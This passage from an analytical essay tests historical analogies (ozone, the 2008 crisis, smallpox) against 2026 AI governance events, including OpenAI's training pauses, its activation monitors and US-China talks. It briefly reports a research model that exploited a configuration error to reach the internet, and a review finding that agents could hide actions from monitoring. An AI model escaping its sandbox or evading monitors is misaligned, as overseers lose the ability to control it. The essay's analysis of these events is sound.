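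OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that they agreed with the researchers about keeping models open to monitoring. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes warnings. The dismissals could still discourage other employees from giving warnings, much as some IMF economists kept quiet before 2008 because they doubted their managers would support them.

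### Pausing at a cost

OpenAI's training pauses are the best evidence against the financial comparison. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Later, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) on the newest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

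OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. It also shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

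Unlike the Federal Reserve after the Bear Stearns funds failed, OpenAI treated its incident as a sign of a general problem and searched for others, which led it to notify so many organisations. It also acted before anything comparable to the collapse of Lehman Brothers had happened. But it still acted only after an incident, and it acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every case in which models used tools.

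The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated. OpenAI may have risked more than this comparison suggests, because its American competitors are closer. Even so, stopping for two weeks while fixing its security doesn't show that a company would stop for two years if nobody knew how to make the next model safe.

### The United States and China

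The first steps between the US and China, the two leading AI powers, have matched the smallpox analogy's predictions rather well. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

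Each government gains from these measures even if it distrusts the other, as each gained from the other's vaccine. An American company is safer if it learns of a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, and China gives up little by reporting it. The superpowers set up their hotline in 1963 only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly ended in war, so agreeing on an AI alert channel before a comparable crisis is an improvement.

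Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement was broader than the commitment Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which was to human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

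This is a promise of mutual restraint, so the germ-weapons treaty is a closer comparison than the vaccine. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a system that recommends a strike and waits for approval can look the same from outside as one that needs no approval, and a small software change could turn one into the other. "Involved" might also mean a careful review by a commander or a tired officer pressing a button every ten seconds. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the American defence secretary had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier to expand the use of AI and drones. That doesn't break the promise, but it shows the temptation to give AI a larger role in war.

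Nobody has publicly caught either side cheating on the Shenzhen understanding, but this is almost no evidence that they are keeping it. The understanding was only two weeks old at the start of December, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme ran for about twenty years after the treaty banning such weapons before Yeltsin admitted it.

The two governments remain rivals in AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said that America "must stay ahead". The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump's own position is unclear. In the same week as his speech against global regulation, he told a reporter that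 he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd writes.

### How the predictions have done

| Case | Prediction | Record to early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Visible harm brings binding rules within a few years | European and some state rules came before the harm; the federal response is mostly voluntary | Too early to say |
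| Ozone | Leading producers come to support rules | Anthropic backs a transparency law and a slowdown | Partly right |
| Ozone | Cheap measures come first | Most rules concern testing and reporting | Right |
| Finance | Officials override insiders' warnings | Largely so in Washington, much less in Brussels and some states | Partly right |
| Finance | Firms police themselves | The September accord, alongside an FTC investigation | Mostly right for the United States |
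| Finance | Serious action follows a serious loss | OpenAI paused after incidents, before any very large loss | Partly wrong |
| Smallpox | Rivals cooperate where both gain | Plans for an alert channel and exchanges on testing | Right, but little delivered yet |
| Smallpox | Somebody secretly breaks a promise of restraint | One vague promise, two weeks old | Untested |

None of the three cases gives the best predictions in every area. The financial crisis best predicts the American federal government's behavior, although it was supposed to be the discouraging exception among the three. The smallpox campaign, which MIRI thought only somewhat analogous to AGI, predicts relations between the great powers surprisingly well, partly because its prediction was easy, since rival governments often agree to things that require them to give up almost nothing.

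### The argument for hope, thirteen years on

The argument for hope requires that warning signs be visible, that safety measures follow, and that those measures be good enough for the danger. The record strongly supports the first. Muehlhauser put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals at more than 10 percent, but that has become less likely because companies now report their own systems' misbehaviour and presidents discuss it at summits. But the signals so far concern hacking and unauthorised actions. An official could take them very seriously and still regard AI as a computer-security problem that better security would solve.

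A few companies and governments have taken measures, while others are waiting. OpenAI acted at some expense, and the European Union and several American states acted before the trouble started. The federal government has ordered reviews, opened an investigation and asked companies for promises. Muehlhauser expected a single answer about "elites" in 2013, but their responses have varied, which may be inadequate if safety depends on the least careful developer.

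The record contains very little evidence that the measures will be sufficient. OpenAI hardened its research systems in August, but a model still got out to the internet in September. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

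Christiano would find some comfort in the fact that the failures came early, did limited damage and led to better controls, which is how he hoped people would learn. Dai could answer that these controls were all tested on systems that people could still shut down. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If that works, its safeguards will improve along with its systems, but the defending models could fail together with the models they guard if they share the same faults, as the tranches of a CDO did when house prices fell everywhere.

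### Two readings of the same record

A hopeful observer would point to how quickly companies and governments have acted and what companies have given up. Less than five months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused training twice, six competitors had agreed to audits with set dates, and the two leading AI powers had agreed to warn each other of serious accidents. By comparison, the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and regulation of derivatives came twelve years after Born's questions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, though not to its model designs, Hindustan Times reports. Voluntary promises can also matter. DuPont's 1975 pledge had no legal force, but senators could still use it to embarrass the company.

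The pessimist counts from an earlier date, May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, leading companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. More than three years later, the White House was again collecting voluntary promises about testing. Five months is not fast in this field either. At the recent growth rate that METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete would more than double in that time.

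The earlier commitments have also proved easy to undo. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI decided on its own when to stop and restart training. A law can be repealed too, but repeal usually requires a public vote and takes much longer.

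The two observers agree on nearly all the facts but differ about how surprising those facts would be if elites were going to fail. The next table uses likelihood ratios to show this disagreement, starting from the worked example's 44 percent probability that elites handle AI well. All the ratios are illustrative.

| Observation | Hopeful reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training after incidents | 2 | 1.1 |
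| Washington chose a voluntary accord | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The United States and China agreed to a dialogue | 1.3 | 1 |
| **Product of the three** | 2.34 | 0.55 |
| **Chance that elites handle AI well** | 65% | 30% |

Most of the gap comes from the first two rows. The hopeful observer thinks a reckless company would have kept training, and so treats the pause as strong evidence that OpenAI is not reckless. The pessimist thinks almost any company would stop for two weeks after its product had broken into someone else's computers, if only to limit its legal liability. The hopeful observer sees the accord as a normal first step, while the pessimist thinks the government had every reason to legislate and chose not to.

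The pessimistic reading of the accord seems stronger, because signing it required little of the companies and both competent and incompetent governments could have accepted it. For the pauses, the hopeful reading is stronger. Liability might explain a halt of a few days, but it doesn't explain a permanent 20 percent increase in the cost of the work OpenAI monitors very well.

### When direct evidence should outweigh the analogies

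In the worked example, past cases could never move the forecast outside the range from 30 to 60 percent, because they were evidence only about elites' general competence. What elites do about AI is evidence about how they will handle AI itself, so it can move the forecast outside that range. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the training of AI systems and let each other's inspectors in. If the chance of such an agreement is 30 percent when elites will handle AI well and 5 percent when they won't, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the agreement would raise a forecast of 44 percent to more than 80 percent.

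Direct evidence should count for more than the analogies when the decision was expensive, when the people making it could have done nothing without facing consequences, and when the situation resembled the one that will matter most. OpenAI's pauses were expensive, but they meet the other two conditions less well, because the public was watching closely and the company already knew roughly how to fix the problem. It would be far more informative if a company halted a profitable model that had caused no public scandal, only because researchers could not show that it was safe. So would a government's decision to let a rival take the lead rather than run an unsafe system.

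Analogies remain the better guide to situations that nobody has yet faced with AI, such as fading attention. No company has yet had to maintain its new AI safeguards through five quiet years like those in which CFC regulation stalled. Similarly, there is no AI treaty to breach yet, so the Soviet weapons programme is the best available warning about how long a government might hide a breach of one.

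The accord's deadlines will soon provide some direct evidence, and the forecaster can set her likelihoods before the deadlines pass. If all six companies announce on time that they have hired auditors, she should hardly change her forecast, because companies of either kind would do that. She should change it a lot if an auditor's finding delays the release of a major model, or if she learns that a company replaced an auditor who tried to delay one.
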